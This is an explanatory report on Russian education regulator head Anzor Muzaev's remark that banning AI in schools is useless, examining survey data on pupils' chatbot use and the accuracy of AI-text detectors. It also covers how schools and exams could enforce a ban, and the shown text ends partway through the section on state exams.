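# The head of Russia's school regulator on AI in schools: what Anzor Muzaev said and what the evidence shows

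## What did Muzaev say, and what does Rosobrnadzor control?

Anzor Muzaev heads Rosobrnadzor, Russia's Federal Service for Supervision in Education and Science. The agency runs the country's school-leaving exams and supervises education from schools to universities. On 29 October 2026, Muzaev told journalists in Murmansk that fighting artificial intelligence in education is useless and that banning it is impossible. He said children should learn to use it as a helper, not as a replacement for their own effort.

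He spoke only of "artificial intelligence". Below, "AI" means generative AI unless the context is clearly wider. Generative AI is software, such as a chatbot, that produces text, solutions, code or images on request, so it can write a pupil's essay or solve a set of equations.

### The statement of 29 October

Muzaev had come to Murmansk to talk about exams. The day before, SeverPost's *В Мурманск прибывает руководитель Рособрнадзора* (2026), a local news item, announced that he would attend an extended board meeting of the regional education ministry on the region's 2025/26 state final exam results and the tasks for the next school year. According to RIA Novosti's *В Рособрнадзоре призвали не нацеливать школьников только на ЕГЭ* (2026), he also told journalists that day that exams have some drawbacks, and that families make "a big mistake" when they steer a child in the last grades towards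 only a few subjects.

Muzaev's remarks on AI come from a second dispatch by the same state news agency, RIA Novosti's *В Рособрнадзоре заявили, что бороться с ИИ бессмысленно* (2026), published a little over two hours after the first. It consists of two direct quotations, with the agency's paraphrase before and between them, so only some of its five claims and one wish are in Muzaev's own words.

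"Fighting artificial intelligence is useless," Muzaev said, because "we will not be able to ban it in any case." He did not explain whether "we" meant Rosobrnadzor, the state, or adults in general. Nor did he say what kind of ban he had in mind, which could be anything from a law against chatbots for minors to a teacher's rule about one essay. His claim is about whether a ban is possible, not whether one is desirable, so someone who wanted to keep AI out of schools could say the same.

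He then said that there is "probably" no need to wait and watch, and that adults need to teach children to turn to AI "as a helper, as a tool", not as a substitute for "what you must exert yourself and do on your own". RIA printed two ellipses in this first quotation, which may mark pauses or cuts.

This contrast is the centre of the statement, and it needs firmer terms than a remark to reporters can supply:

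- **Helper use** means that a pupil does the task and asks AI for hints, explanations or feedback.
- **Replacement use** means that AI does the task and the pupil hands in the result.

A pupil who writes an essay and then asks a chatbot where the argument is weak is using it as a helper, while one who pastes in the essay question and submits the answer is using it as a replacement. Many cases fall in between, such as a pupil who takes an outline from the chatbot and writes the paragraphs alone. For these, Muzaev's phrase offers a rough test of whether the chatbot has replaced work that the pupil was supposed to do by effort. The borrowed outline does so if the teacher set the essay to practise planning an argument, but it may not if the aim was to practise writing clear sentences. A pupil therefore cannot always tell help from replacement without knowing the purpose of the task.

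RIA only paraphrased the remaining two claims. It reported Muzaev as saying that many people had once been sceptical of computers in educational institutions and had predicted a fall in the level of education, and that this fall did not happen. The dispatch contains no evidence for the comparison and no detail on which computers, which decade or which measure of "level" he meant.

RIA next reported that some countries are now moving from tests to oral exams, which reduces the scope for using AI. It did not attribute this sentence to anyone, but Muzaev is the likely source, since the sentence stands between a paraphrase of him and a quotation from him. Life.ru's *Глава Рособрнадзора Музаев назвал бессмысленной борьбу с ИИ в школах* (2026), published the next morning, did attribute the point to him, but this is weak confirmation because the article looks like a rewrite of RIA's and contains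 no new quotations. Better support comes from Govorit Moskva's *Рособрнадзор рассказал об эксперименте по проверке домашних заданий с помощью ИИ* (2026), which reported that on 17 November Muzaev himself predicted a shift towards oral and practical assessment at all levels of education because of AI.

Muzaev closed by saying that all of humanity is trying to solve this problem, but that he would like Russia to be "the very first" and to meet the challenge well. Life.ru softened this to a wish that Russia be one of the first.

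Two other differences of wording matter more, because they affect what people believe he said. Muzaev's word in the quotation is *bespolezno*, "useless", but the reporters chose *bessmyslenno*, "pointless", for the dispatch's title and opening sentence. The two words are close, but "useless" is a judgement that the effort will fail, while "pointless" can also suggest that there is nothing worth defending. Muzaev's next sentences show that he thinks the pupil's own work is worth defending. Even so, a summary at the top of RIA's page, which the agency labels as the product of its own AI, attributes the idea to him using the word "pointless", and Life.ru put the word in its headline.

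The second difference is scope. RIA wrote of *uchebnye zavedeniya*, "educational institutions", which include colleges and universities. Life.ru's headline narrowed this to schools. The narrower version is defensible here because Muzaev spoke of teaching "children" on a day devoted to school exams. But he did not limit his point to schools, and in July he had described AI as a problem for every level of education.

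### What Rosobrnadzor controls

Muzaev was born in 1974 in Gudermes, Chechnya, according to OpenSanctions, a database of sanctioned and politically exposed people. He holds a Russian candidate's degree, roughly a PhD, in technical sciences. He became acting head of Rosobrnadzor in February 2020 and its permanent head that August. His predecessor, Sergei Kravtsov, had led the agency since 2013 and left to become minister of education, a post he still holds.

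The agency's best-known work is testing. Three sets of tests recur in any discussion of Russian schools:

- The **EGE**, or Unified State Exam, comes at the end of grade 11, the last year of school. Universities use the results for admission.
- The **OGE** is the state exam at the end of grade 9.
- The **VPR**, or All-Russian Check Works, are standardised tests that pupils sit in their own schools.

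Rosobrnadzor's programme document *Паспорт комплекса процессных мероприятий «Качество образования»* (2025) sets out the agency's wider duties. Rosobrnadzor has to hold the state final exams, keep them objective and develop the technology for them. It also has to improve the procedures for measuring how well pupils have mastered the school curriculum, and it supervises the regional authorities, which carry out some delegated federal powers in education. The federal budget allots the whole programme about 14.6 billion roubles for 2022 to 2030.

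Licensing and accreditation make up the other half of its work. A licence permits an institution to teach; accreditation is the state's confirmation that its programmes meet official requirements. Both have become lighter. Muzaev (2023) listed the changes in a June 2023 presentation: a licence decision in five working days instead of 45, an assessment of documents alone instead of documents and a site visit, and accreditation with no expiry date, which schools previously had to renew every 12 years and universities and colleges every six. Through these procedures the agency sees an institution's documents but learns very little about how pupils write essays at home.

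The same presentation shows that Rosobrnadzor accredits schools against seven indicators, but the ministries approve those indicators. The Education Ministry (Minprosveshcheniya), headed by Kravtsov, approves them for schools and sets school policy and curricula. A separate ministry is responsible for higher education. Kravtsov's ministry is therefore responsible for deciding whether pupils should have lessons about AI and what those lessons should contain, and for the new school course on the subject.

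So when Muzaev says that adults need to teach children to use AI well, he is recommending something his agency cannot order. His main influence is through the exams. Teachers and families prepare for what the exams reward, as Muzaev acknowledges when he complains about narrow preparation for the EGE, so a change in exam format can affect teaching even in classrooms that inspectors don't visit.

Rosobrnadzor helps make rules, and its activity report for the third quarter of 2025, *Отчет о выполнении Плана деятельности* (2025), begins with the coordination of work on legal acts. But Muzaev made the Murmansk remark while answering journalists on a working trip. He announced no order or draft, and his words changed no regulation. Schools that already restricted chatbots could continue to do so. Three weeks later, he said that the EGE and OGE would see no serious changes in 2027 and that there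 were no plans to abolish them, as Churilova (2026) reported in *Глава Рособрнадзора рассказал, доверят ли ИИ проверку развернутых ответов ЕГЭ*.

### From the first ChatGPT disputes to October 2026

Russia's argument about AI in education began in early February 2023, when Alexander Zhadan, a student at the Russian State University for the Humanities in Moscow, announced on Twitter that he had written his thesis with ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, and had passed. He spent 23 hours writing prompts and translating the answers into Russian. The university summoned him for talks after the story spread, and he kept his diploma, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Student Allowed to Keep Diploma for ChatGPT-Written Thesis* (2023). This was close to pure replacement use, as defined above, although Zhadan said the text definitely needed editing by hand.

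By the end of that summer, one Moscow university had allowed students to use ChatGPT in their theses if they analysed and reworked the borrowed material. Its rector, Igor Remorenko, called for common rules and described a ban as "the easiest way, but hardly effective", as www1.ru's *AI as a gift for September 1* (2023) reported. Muzaev made a similar argument more than three years later, in October 2026. However, Remorenko was speaking of adults writing theses, and the case for letting them decide how to use a chatbot does not automatically apply to children who are still learning to write.

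Most of Muzaev's remarks on AI in schools date from 2026. In June he called for homework that AI would not do for the child, as Karpova reported in *Музаев* (2026). His fullest statement before Murmansk came on 17 July, at a Moscow press conference on the EGE resits. He said there that AI is "probably" the biggest challenge now facing education at every level. RIA Novosti's *Музаев назвал самый большой вызов для системы образования* (2026) paraphrased him as saying that a ban would be a radical and wrong decision because children and adults already use AI actively. The challenge, he said, is that "we must learn" to apply AI for the good of education and teach others to do so.

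Between July and October the conclusion stayed the same, but the argument against a ban became more absolute. In July it was that a ban would be the wrong choice, which implies that one was possible. In October it was that nobody could impose one. The change may be smaller than it seems, because the July wording on the ban is the agency's, not Muzaev's, and the reason given with it, that everybody already uses AI, is at least partly an argument about feasibility. The distinction between AI as a helper and AI as a replacement is more clearly new in October. In July Muzaev had asked for beneficial use without indicating what would count as harmful. These remarks span only a few months, so they do not show whether he would have taken the same view of Zhadan's thesis in 2023.

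Exams are one area where Muzaev does not regard fighting AI as useless. At the same July press conference, he said the agency had for the first time seen attempts to use AI in the EGE, by "a large number" of people. Officials detected the cases in time and annulled the papers, according to RIA Novosti's *Музаев рассказал о попытках использования ИИ для сдачи ЕГЭ* (2026). In November the agency proposed holding university exams in rooms without a phone signal, according to Moskva 24's *Рособрнадзор предложил создать комнаты без связи для проведения экзаменов в вузах* (2026).

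Taken literally, "we will not be able to ban it in any case" contradicts what Rosobrnadzor does every June, when it keeps AI out of exams. Muzaev more likely meant AI in everyday study, where pupils work at home on their own devices, not in supervised exams. He did not make this distinction in Murmansk, but his claim about bans is plausible only if it applies.

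## How many pupils use AI for schoolwork, and for what?

Muzaev gave no numbers in Murmansk, but his claim that a ban would fail depends partly on how many pupils already use AI. Education Minister Kravtsov told the state news service Vesti on 20 November 2026 that "practically all" Russian pupils use AI "to one degree or another", according to Verpeta's *Кравцов назвал искусственный интеллект большим вызовом для образования* (2026).

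Kravtsov's evidence was an open lesson he had held with German Gref, the head of Sberbank. The two men asked children in grades 5 to 7 whether they used AI. Kravtsov said that practically all of them did and that most used an American model. One lesson cannot represent a whole country's schools. The setting was also unusual, because the children were answering a minister and the head of a bank that makes its own chatbot, GigaChat. Some may have said yes because their classmates did. The phrase "to one degree or another" also covers both a child who has used a chatbot once and one who gets every essay from it.

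### From "practically all" to a weekly habit

The fullest Russian figures come from a 2026 study by the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a state university in Moscow. About 79% of pupils in grades 6–11 use AI, including 87% in the senior grades, according to *Нейросети стали частью школьной жизни* (2026) in the trade publication Sostav, which took the figures from Vedomosti's *НИУ ВШЭ: большинство школьников пользуются нейросетями, но плохо распознают ИИ* (2026). In July, Life.ru's *«Как ПДД»* (2026) had reported HSE figures of 68% for grades 6 and 7 and 90% for seniors.

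"Practically all" is therefore a fair description of the oldest pupils, but about a third of children the age of those at Kravtsov's lesson did not use AI. The gap may have narrowed since, because AI spread widely among children only during the 2025/26 school year, according to the HSE data, and Kravtsov was speaking some months after that year ended.

Press accounts of the study disagree on which grades the 79% covers. Sostav gives it for grades 6–11, but the summary of an article by Alexander Milkus, the head of an HSE laboratory on media in education, gives it for grades 6–9 only (Milkus's *«ИИ для них — оракул»* (2026)). A rough calculation that assumes equal numbers of respondents in each grade supports Sostav's range. An average of 79% across grades 6–9 would require about 90% in grades 8 and 9, as high as among seniors. Across grades 6–11, about 80% in those two grades would be enough,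 which fits a steady rise with age. Neither Sostav nor Life.ru gave the number of pupils or the wording of the question, so readers cannot work out a margin of error.

A second survey, by a separate team, found almost the same share. An association that organises the student contest "I am a Professional" questioned 600 Russian pupils aged 14 and 15 online between February and April 2026, and 78% said they already used AI, as Izmailov reported in *Исследование: 78% российских подростков используют ИИ как обычный инструмент* (2026). The true share at that age could be somewhat lower, because an online survey by a contest organiser may attract keen pupils who spend a lot of time on the internet.

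Neither total measures how often pupils use AI, since both count a pupil who tried a chatbot once the same as one who opens it every day. Frequency matters more to anyone planning a ban, and the weekly shares are lower. Sostav reports that 60% of respondents in the HSE study used AI at least once a week. In a class of 25, about 20 pupils would use AI, 15 of them weekly. RuNews24.ru's *«Почти 90% старшеклассников пользуются ИИ»* (2026) put the weekly share at two thirds, but it also described as "regular" use what other outlets had simply called use.

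A pupil who uses AI every week may still do most of their homework without it. Daily use is rarer, but CNews's *Каждая третья семья в России ежедневно использует нейросети для подготовки к школьным занятиям* (2026) reported that one family in three uses AI every day to prepare for school. That figure comes from Dnevnik.ru, a digital education platform with a commercial interest in showing that families study online. It also counts families rather than pupils, so it may include households where only a parent uses AI.

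Parents report less use than pupils do. In September 2026, 62% of Russian parents said their children use AI, according to Lapteva's *Две трети школьников в России уже используют ИИ, половина - для учебы* (2026). The figure seems to come from a survey by Finuslugi, a financial marketplace. Age may explain part of the gap, since parents of younger children could have answered too. But many parents do not know whether their children use AI, including almost a quarter of the adults in another survey, which CNews reported in *Доверяют и не проверяют* (2026). The Alliance for the Protection of Children in the Digital Environment produced that research with HSE and MTS, a telecoms company that also sells AI products.

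Parents and pupils also differ on which chatbots children use. Parents in the Finuslugi survey most often named two Russian assistants, Yandex's Alisa AI (45%) and GigaChat (36%), followed by ChatGPT (33%) and the Chinese DeepSeek (15%), according to Govorit Moskva's *Исследование: две трети школьников уже используют нейросети* (2026). Sostav's list of the services most popular with pupils in the HSE study begins with ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and Kravtsov's class mostly used an American model. Parents may notice the Russian assistants more because the whole family uses them. Alisa is also the voice in Yandex's smart speakers, so some parents may have been thinking of a child who asks a speaker about the weather.

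Using AI for schoolwork is also common in the United States, where more than half of teenagers use chatbots for it, according to a survey by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, described in The New York Times' *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). The closest Russian figure is the 71% in the "I am a Professional" survey who named study as a purpose, since the 78% and 79% figures cover any use of AI. That share is higher than the American one, but the Russian survey covered teenagers of only two ages and the two surveys' questions were worded differently.

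### What pupils do with the answers

Pupils tend to describe using AI as a helper. In the HSE study, they most often used it to get hard topics explained in simple language and to find information for lessons. The American teenagers gave similar answers. Nearly half had used chatbots for research, more than 40% for help with mathematics problems and more than a third to edit their own writing.

These categories do not clearly separate getting help with schoolwork from having AI do it. A pupil who asks a chatbot to explain a quadratic equation usually gets the worked solution too, and may copy it without reading the explanation. "Help solving math problems" could mean a hint about the first step or a finished answer. The "I am a Professional" survey grouped written reports, problems and explanations under the single heading of study, so its 71% includes an unknown mix of pupils who wanted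 to understand a topic and pupils who wanted a report to hand in.

The alliance's survey comes closer to measuring the distinction, because it covered what teenagers do once they have an answer from AI. The largest group, 32%, said they analyse and refine the result themselves. Another 22.5% said they use some of the AI's wording and facts. Only 13.7% said their first step is to check independently whether the information is true.

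The 32% start from AI's output rather than their own attempt, so even if they work conscientiously, they may have skipped the part of the work that the teacher wanted them to practise. A questionnaire cannot show whether they did. The three replies add up to only 68%. If each teenager could choose only one, almost a third did something else with the answer, and that group would include any who handed it in unchanged.

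Asked about the advantages of AI, 63% of the same teenagers named saving time and making the task easier, while 37% named a wish to understand the subject better. The two shares add up to exactly 100%, so the teenagers probably had to pick one answer. A pupil can want both, and saving time on a dull task is not cheating. Still, Muzaev's ideal that pupils should use AI only where it leaves the effort to them conflicts with the advantage most of them named. Testing whether pupils who use AI to reduce effort learn less requires experiments rather than surveys.

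About 80% of pupils in the HSE study had come across errors in AI's answers, so blind trust doesn't explain why few of the teenagers in the alliance's survey put checking first. According to CNews's account of the research, a teenager can improve the structure and style of an answer while leaving its factual errors in place. A teacher would then receive a text that reads like the pupil's own work but contains the chatbot's mistakes.

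All these figures probably understate copying. The HSE researchers warned that real use may be higher than they measured because some teenagers hide it to avoid suspicion of cheating, RuNews24.ru reported. Pupils who hide that they use AI have even more reason to hide that it wrote their homework. Others may underreport unintentionally, because a pupil who changes a few sentences in a generated essay can sincerely describe this as refining the result.

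In the Finuslugi survey, half of the parents said they had noticed a child hiding the use of AI in homework at least once. Kravtsov said that many pupils effectively do not do their homework and take ready-made answers instead, but he gave no figure.

Pew avoided part of the problem by asking teenagers about cheating at their schools, not whether they themselves had used chatbots to write essays or generate other assignments. Nearly 60% said that students at their school used chatbots to cheat "very often" or "somewhat often". This approach avoids the fear of confessing but creates an error in the other direction, because if three pupils in a school boast about their generated essays, hundreds of schoolmates can report that cheating goes on. The 60% therefore measures how normal cheating seems to teenagers, and the share who actually cheat could be far smaller.

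Records of real conversations with chatbots would be better evidence than surveys because they don't depend on pupils' memory or honesty. They would show whether a pupil pasted in the question or a draft, but not whether the pupil then copied the chatbot's reply, rewrote it or discarded it and started again. For now, the surveys suggest that most teenagers use AI for study, that many use it for explanations, and that an unknown but substantial number let it do at least part of the work.

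### What adults want

Russian adults are more willing to have schools teach about AI than to let children use it for schoolwork. In a poll by the job site Avito Rabota, which RIA Novosti published on 2 October 2026, 64% of Russians said that pupils should study AI as part of the school curriculum (*Более половины россиян считают, что ИИ стоит изучать в школе, показал опрос*, 2026). This included 28% who wanted a separate subject and 36% who preferred lessons or modules within existing ones. About 12% thought that pupils should explore AI on their own, outside school hours. RIA did not give the sample size or explain how the site chose its respondents.

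The largest group of respondents, 30%, said schools should first teach safety and the protection of personal data. Another 26% chose using AI in a future profession, and 25% chose searching for information, including for study. Grade 5 was the most popular grade to start in, chosen by 26%, while 10% would start in primary school.

Russians were much less receptive to AI for homework. VCIOM, a state-owned pollster, found in September that about 46% of Russians would not let children use AI for school assignments and another 30% would allow it only in certain subjects, as Lvova reported in *Эксперты назвали причину опасений родителей по поводу использования ИИ в учебе* (2026). The two polls are compatible, since a person can want children to learn how chatbots work and still want them to write their own essays. Many of the people who would welcome Muzaev's lessons on AI may therefore also favour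 the restrictions he calls useless.

A survey by Uchi.ru, an online learning platform, and the internet group Mail gave results more favourable to AI. It asked 2,500 Russians which parts of helping a child with schoolwork they would hand over to AI. Two thirds were ready to hand over something, and one in five would hand over nothing, according to RIA Novosti's *Опрос: две трети россиян готовы переложить на ИИ помощь ребенку с учебой* (2026). Explaining difficult topics and finding information came first, at 20%, followed by checking homework at 18% and help with reports and presentations at 16%. Both companies sell digital services. They also asked about relieving adults of a chore, whereas VCIOM asked about permission for children, and parents may well answer the two questions differently.

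About 40% of teachers also use AI in their own work, and 33% adapt generated templates to their classes, according to RIA Novosti's *СМИ рассказали, сколько учителей используют ИИ в своей работе* (2026), which cited the news site Gazeta.ru. A school that bans chatbots for pupils would therefore often be asking teachers to enforce a rule they don't follow themselves. Pupils may think this is hypocritical, but it isn't, because a teacher who generates a worksheet already knows the subject.

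In the Finuslugi survey, 44% of parents believed that AI weakens children's ability to think for themselves, and a quarter believed the opposite, but only 20% disapproved of its use in study, and 22% encouraged it. Among parents who had caught a child hiding their use of AI, almost 30% tried to explain why pupils should not hand their work over to it, 17% saw nothing wrong, and 7% scolded the child.

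## Can schools enforce a ban on AI?

A ban on AI works only if somebody can notice when a pupil breaks it, and the chance of that depends on where the pupil is working. At home, nobody from the school is present. In a lesson, one teacher watches a whole class, while a state exam room has both staff and a camera. Muzaev's claim that nobody can ban AI may therefore be true in some settings but not others.

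### Homework and AI-text detectors

A teacher who marks homework sees only the finished text, so a school that bans AI at home has to judge from the text whether a pupil used it. An **AI-text detector** is a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Most detectors give a text a score and label it AI-written if the score is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also produces more **false positives**, pupils' own texts that the detector wrongly labels as AI-written.

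Older detectors measure how predictable a text is. Chatbots build sentences out of likely next words, so their writing tends to hold fewer surprises than a person's. The detector runs the text through a language model and records the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. The average surprise per word is

H = −(1/N) × [log P(word 1) + log P(word 2) + … + log P(word N)],

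where N is the number of words and each probability takes account of the words before it. Researchers often convert H into **perplexity**, which is e^H. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words each time.

Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, measured H, the natural log of perplexity, for Czech texts. A lower H means more predictable text. Human texts from a national corpus averaged 3.30 (a perplexity of about 27), and AI imitations of them averaged 2.14 (about 8.5). But thesis abstracts that students wrote before ChatGPT averaged 2.34, much closer to the AI texts than to the other human ones. Formulaic human prose is predictable too, so a school essay that follows a taught plan could also look suspicious.

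Many newer detectors are classifiers, neural networks trained on a large number of texts labelled "human" or "AI" until they can tell the two apart. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested three commercial detectors, Pangram and Originality.ai work this way, while GPTZero relies on perplexity and on how much it varies through a text.

A classifier can pick up patterns that no simple formula captures, but some may have nothing to do with authorship. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) built a classifier for Russian and made small changes to texts it had already scored. Removing the bold type from one AI-written document, without changing any characters in the text, lowered the estimated probability of AI authorship from at least 0.97 to at most 0.23 in all six versions of the classifier that applied to it.

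Watermarks work differently, because the company that runs the chatbot has to add them. For each word it writes, a chatbot can usually choose among several suitable options. A secret key divides these into two halves, and the software slightly favours one half. In 200 words of ordinary writing, about 100 would fall in the favoured half by chance. If 130 did, anyone with the key could be almost certain that the text came from that chatbot. Google has put a watermark of this general type into text from its Gemini chatbot. But a school could not rely on watermarks alone, since a pupil can choose a chatbot without one, and thorough rewording weakens the pattern.

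### How often detectors are wrong

The best commercial detectors now rarely mistake ordinary human prose for AI writing. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, ranging from restaurant reviews to novels, and had four AI models write a counterpart to each. Three commercial detectors wrongly flagged 1% or less of the medium and long human passages and at most 2.4% of the short ones. An open-source detector wrongly flagged between 31% and 78%, depending on the genre, so a teacher who relied on it could falsely accuse many honest students.

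Jabarian and Imas tuned each detector's threshold on the same passages they used to test it, which makes the detectors look more accurate than they are. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages written by Claude Opus 4, one of the models tested.

Epoch AI ran a similar test with newer AI models and the June 2026 versions of the detectors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), most of them fiction. All three detectors caught at least 99% of the passages that the models wrote from simple requests, such as a request for a story about a lost dog.

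Neither test included school essays. The closest evidence comes from Al Ali and colleagues, who ran 100 essays by Czech schoolchildren through Plagramme, a commercial detector, which wrongly flagged one. A detector they trained themselves wrongly flagged 38% of a larger set of such essays, though it was almost perfect on the kind of text it was trained on.

A detector's error rate also depends on which verdicts a school counts as AI use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on real university application essays from before ChatGPT's release. Both detectors rarely labeled these essays "AI". But GPTZero's error rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and less confident verdicts were also counted. A school that treats every hint of AI as a violation loses much of the accuracy that the maker advertises.

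The best-known criticism of AI detectors is that they discriminate against people writing in a second language. It rests on a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, who found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by Chinese students, against 5% of essays by American eighth-graders. When Al Ali and colleagues ran the same essays through Plagramme, it flagged 23% of the Chinese students' essays and none of the Americans', a smaller but still large gap. They found no systematic bias in Czech, probably because its complicated endings lead learners to make many grammatical errors, which make their writing less predictable. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) also describes the evidence on bias as mixed. Russian has complicated endings too, so the Czech result may hold for pupils in Russia who speak another language at home, but none of these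 studies tested such pupils.

Detection results for Russian depend heavily on the kind of text. Batura, Bruches and colleagues (2025), in *AINL-Eval 2025 Shared Task*, ran a contest on 52,305 scientific abstracts, some of them generated by Sberbank's GigaChat-Lite, and the best entries performed strongly. Kirichenko tested a classifier on a wider range of texts, including news, fiction and translations. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of human texts in the median test and 31% in the worst, where it judged marketing copy without having trained on any.

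These figures are for Kirichenko's own classifier, so they don't estimate the error rate of a tool that a Russian school might buy. They do show how badly a detector can fail on a type of writing missing from its training. None of these studies tested Russian school essays. Kirichenko concluded that a "machine text" verdict "cannot serve as grounds for accusation".

The main weakness of today's detectors is that they miss some AI-written text. In Epoch AI's test, models also wrote passages imitating an author after reading five samples of that author's work. The detectors missed between 10% and 18% of these imitations, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones. A pupil could try the same thing by pasting a few old essays into a chatbot.

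Rewording AI text makes it even harder to detect. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that paraphrasing sharply lowered detectors' accuracy on text from DeepSeek, one of the chatbots most popular with Russian pupils. Some companies sell "humanisers", programs that rewrite AI text to get it past detectors. When Jabarian and Imas ran AI passages through one called StealthGPT, GPTZero missed about half or more of them in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer ones.

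A year later, in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rewrite 642 academic abstracts, then ran the rewrites through a different humaniser, Undetectable AI. Pangram did no better than GPTZero, and each missed at least 96% of the results. The two studies used different humanisers, detector versions and types of text, so they do not prove that Pangram got worse. More likely, some humanisers work far better than others against a given detector. A pupil needs only one humaniser that works, and can test the result on a detector before handing it in.

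Students can also make AI text harder to detect by translating it. Kirichenko cites a large Russian study from 2024 in which detectors recognised freely generated AI text with 99% accuracy but machine-translated text with only 62%, where guessing would give about 50%. Zhadan, the Moscow student who wrote his thesis with ChatGPT, had translated its answers into Russian.

Karr and colleagues also tested a milder use of AI, asking a model to improve the prose of abstracts that researchers had already written. The detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the improved versions. The prompt asked for more than corrected grammar, so the rewriting was substantial and some schools would forbid it, but the ideas were still the researchers' own. Detectors find traces of AI in the wording. They cannot show whether a pupil did the thinking first, which is the distinction Muzaev wants pupils to respect.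 A school that relied on detectors could punish a pupil who had AI polish an honest draft and miss one who put a generated essay through a humaniser.

### What a flag proves about one pupil

Even with a good detector, a school can struggle to decide whether a particular child used AI. Suppose pupils hand in 1,000 essays, and a detector catches 80% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The share of flagged essays that are false alarms depends on how many pupils used AI.

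| | 300 essays AI-written | 100 essays AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays flagged | 240 | 80 |
| Pupils' own essays flagged | 14 | 18 |
| All flagged essays | 254 | 98 |
| Innocent share of flagged essays | 5.5% | 18% |
| AI-written essays missed | 60 | 20 |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns. If p is the share of essays that are AI-written, d is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is its false-positive rate, then the share of flagged essays that are not AI-written is f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp]. As fewer pupils cheat, p falls and each flag becomes weaker evidence. The maker's claim that the detector wrongly flags "only 2%" therefore does not mean that a flagged pupil is 98% likely to have cheated.

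No teacher knows p. Surveys of Russian pupils show that AI use is very common, but not how many essays AI writes, so a school cannot tell which column applies to it. If it fails everyone whose essay is flagged, it punishes 14 honest pupils and misses 60 cheats in the first case, and punishes 18 honest pupils and misses 20 cheats in the second.

Over a school year, a pupil who writes 20 essays, with a 2% chance of a false flag on each, has about a one-in-three chance of being falsely flagged at least once (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). This assumes that the errors are independent, which they probably are not. A detector may repeatedly flag a pupil whose natural style resembles AI text, and a teacher could easily mistake the repeated flags for proof.

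A stricter threshold reduces false accusations. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution decide what share of honest writers it is willing to accuse, then set the threshold to stay below that share. With a limit of 0.5% and the same 80% catch rate, the second column would have four or five innocent pupils instead of 18. In their test, only Pangram met that limit without missing much more AI text. A few honest pupils would still be accused, and they would have no easy defence, because it is harder to prove that you wrote something than to cast doubt on it.

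Teachers could also run the detector only on essays that already look suspicious. If half of those are AI-written, only 2.4% of the flagged essays will have been written by the pupil. But the suspicion has to come from something other than the wording, because a teacher who picks out unusually smooth prose may be selecting the honest essays that the detector is most likely to misjudge. A citation of a book the pupil has clearly never read is a better reason to check.

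A flag is therefore enough reason to talk to a pupil, but not to fail them. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision history and the author's own explanation of the work. Some of these checks are quick. For example, a pupil who wrote an essay on Friday can usually explain on Monday why the second paragraph comes before the third, although a nervous child may struggle and one who cheated may have prepared an answer.

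AI detectors can't check much of the homework pupils do. The solution to a quadratic equation looks the same whoever found it, and one-line answers are too short to judge. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Originality.ai returned no score for some passages of under 50 words. If pupils copy a chatbot's answer into an exercise book by hand, the teacher has to digitise it before running it through a detector.

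A rule against using AI for homework can still be useful. Teachers cannot watch for copying at home either, yet some pupils obey the rule against copying from classmates because they think it is fair or fear an awkward question. The same may be true of AI. But such a rule mainly restrains pupils who are willing to follow it, and it puts them at a disadvantage if marks depend on homework. Muzaev is largely right that schools cannot enforce a ban on AI in homework, though he goes too far if he means that a rule would change nobody's behaviour.

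### Ordinary lessons

A school can control the network and devices that pupils use in the classroom, but not those they use at home. A network filter blocks any address on a list of forbidden sites. It is cheap, applies to every pupil at once and doesn't require the school to accuse anyone. But it works only on the school's own network and devices, so a pupil with a phone and mobile data can get round it in seconds.

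In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT came out, New York City's education department blocked it on school networks and devices, citing harm to learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of its answers. Individual schools could ask for access. In May the schools chancellor, David Banks, reversed the policy in an article for the education news site Chalkbeat. He wrote that the department, in its initial fear, had overlooked what AI could do for pupils and teachers, and that pupils would need to understand it in their working lives.

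The reversal is weak evidence that bans fail, though people often cite it as proof. Banks mainly argued that the block was the wrong policy, not that the city could not enforce it. The four-month block also did not test whether pupils learned more without ChatGPT in school.

A Russian federal law of December 2023 forbids pupils to use mobile phones during lessons except in emergencies. The law is not aimed at chatbots, but phones are the easiest way for pupils to reach one and the most obvious way around a school's network filter. If the school also filters its own computers, pupils have few other ways to use AI in class.

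The rest of the enforcement depends on the teacher, who has to notice a phone under a desk while explaining something to the rest of the class. Filters also become harder to maintain as AI spreads into other software. A school can block a chatbot's address, but search engines now show AI-generated summaries, and many text editors can generate a paragraph. To remove these features, a school would have to block tools that it wants pupils to use. The simplest solution is a lesson with pen and paper, where a teacher can enforce a ban on AI about as well as a ban on talking.

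Blocking a service for a whole country is harder. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia when it launched, but Zhadan used it within about two months. Russian pupils also got around OpenAI's restriction, and ChatGPT now ranks first in a list of the chatbots most popular with them.

### State exams

Rosobrnadzor keeps AI out of the EGE mainly by banning phones and other means of communication from the exam room. Staff check people with metal detectors at the entrance, and every room has a camera. A parent observer was present at every exam site in 2026, according to Verpeta's *Нарушений прав участников на ЕГЭ-2026 не зафиксировано* (2026). The parents are there to watch the organisers, not the children, which guards against staff helping candidates.

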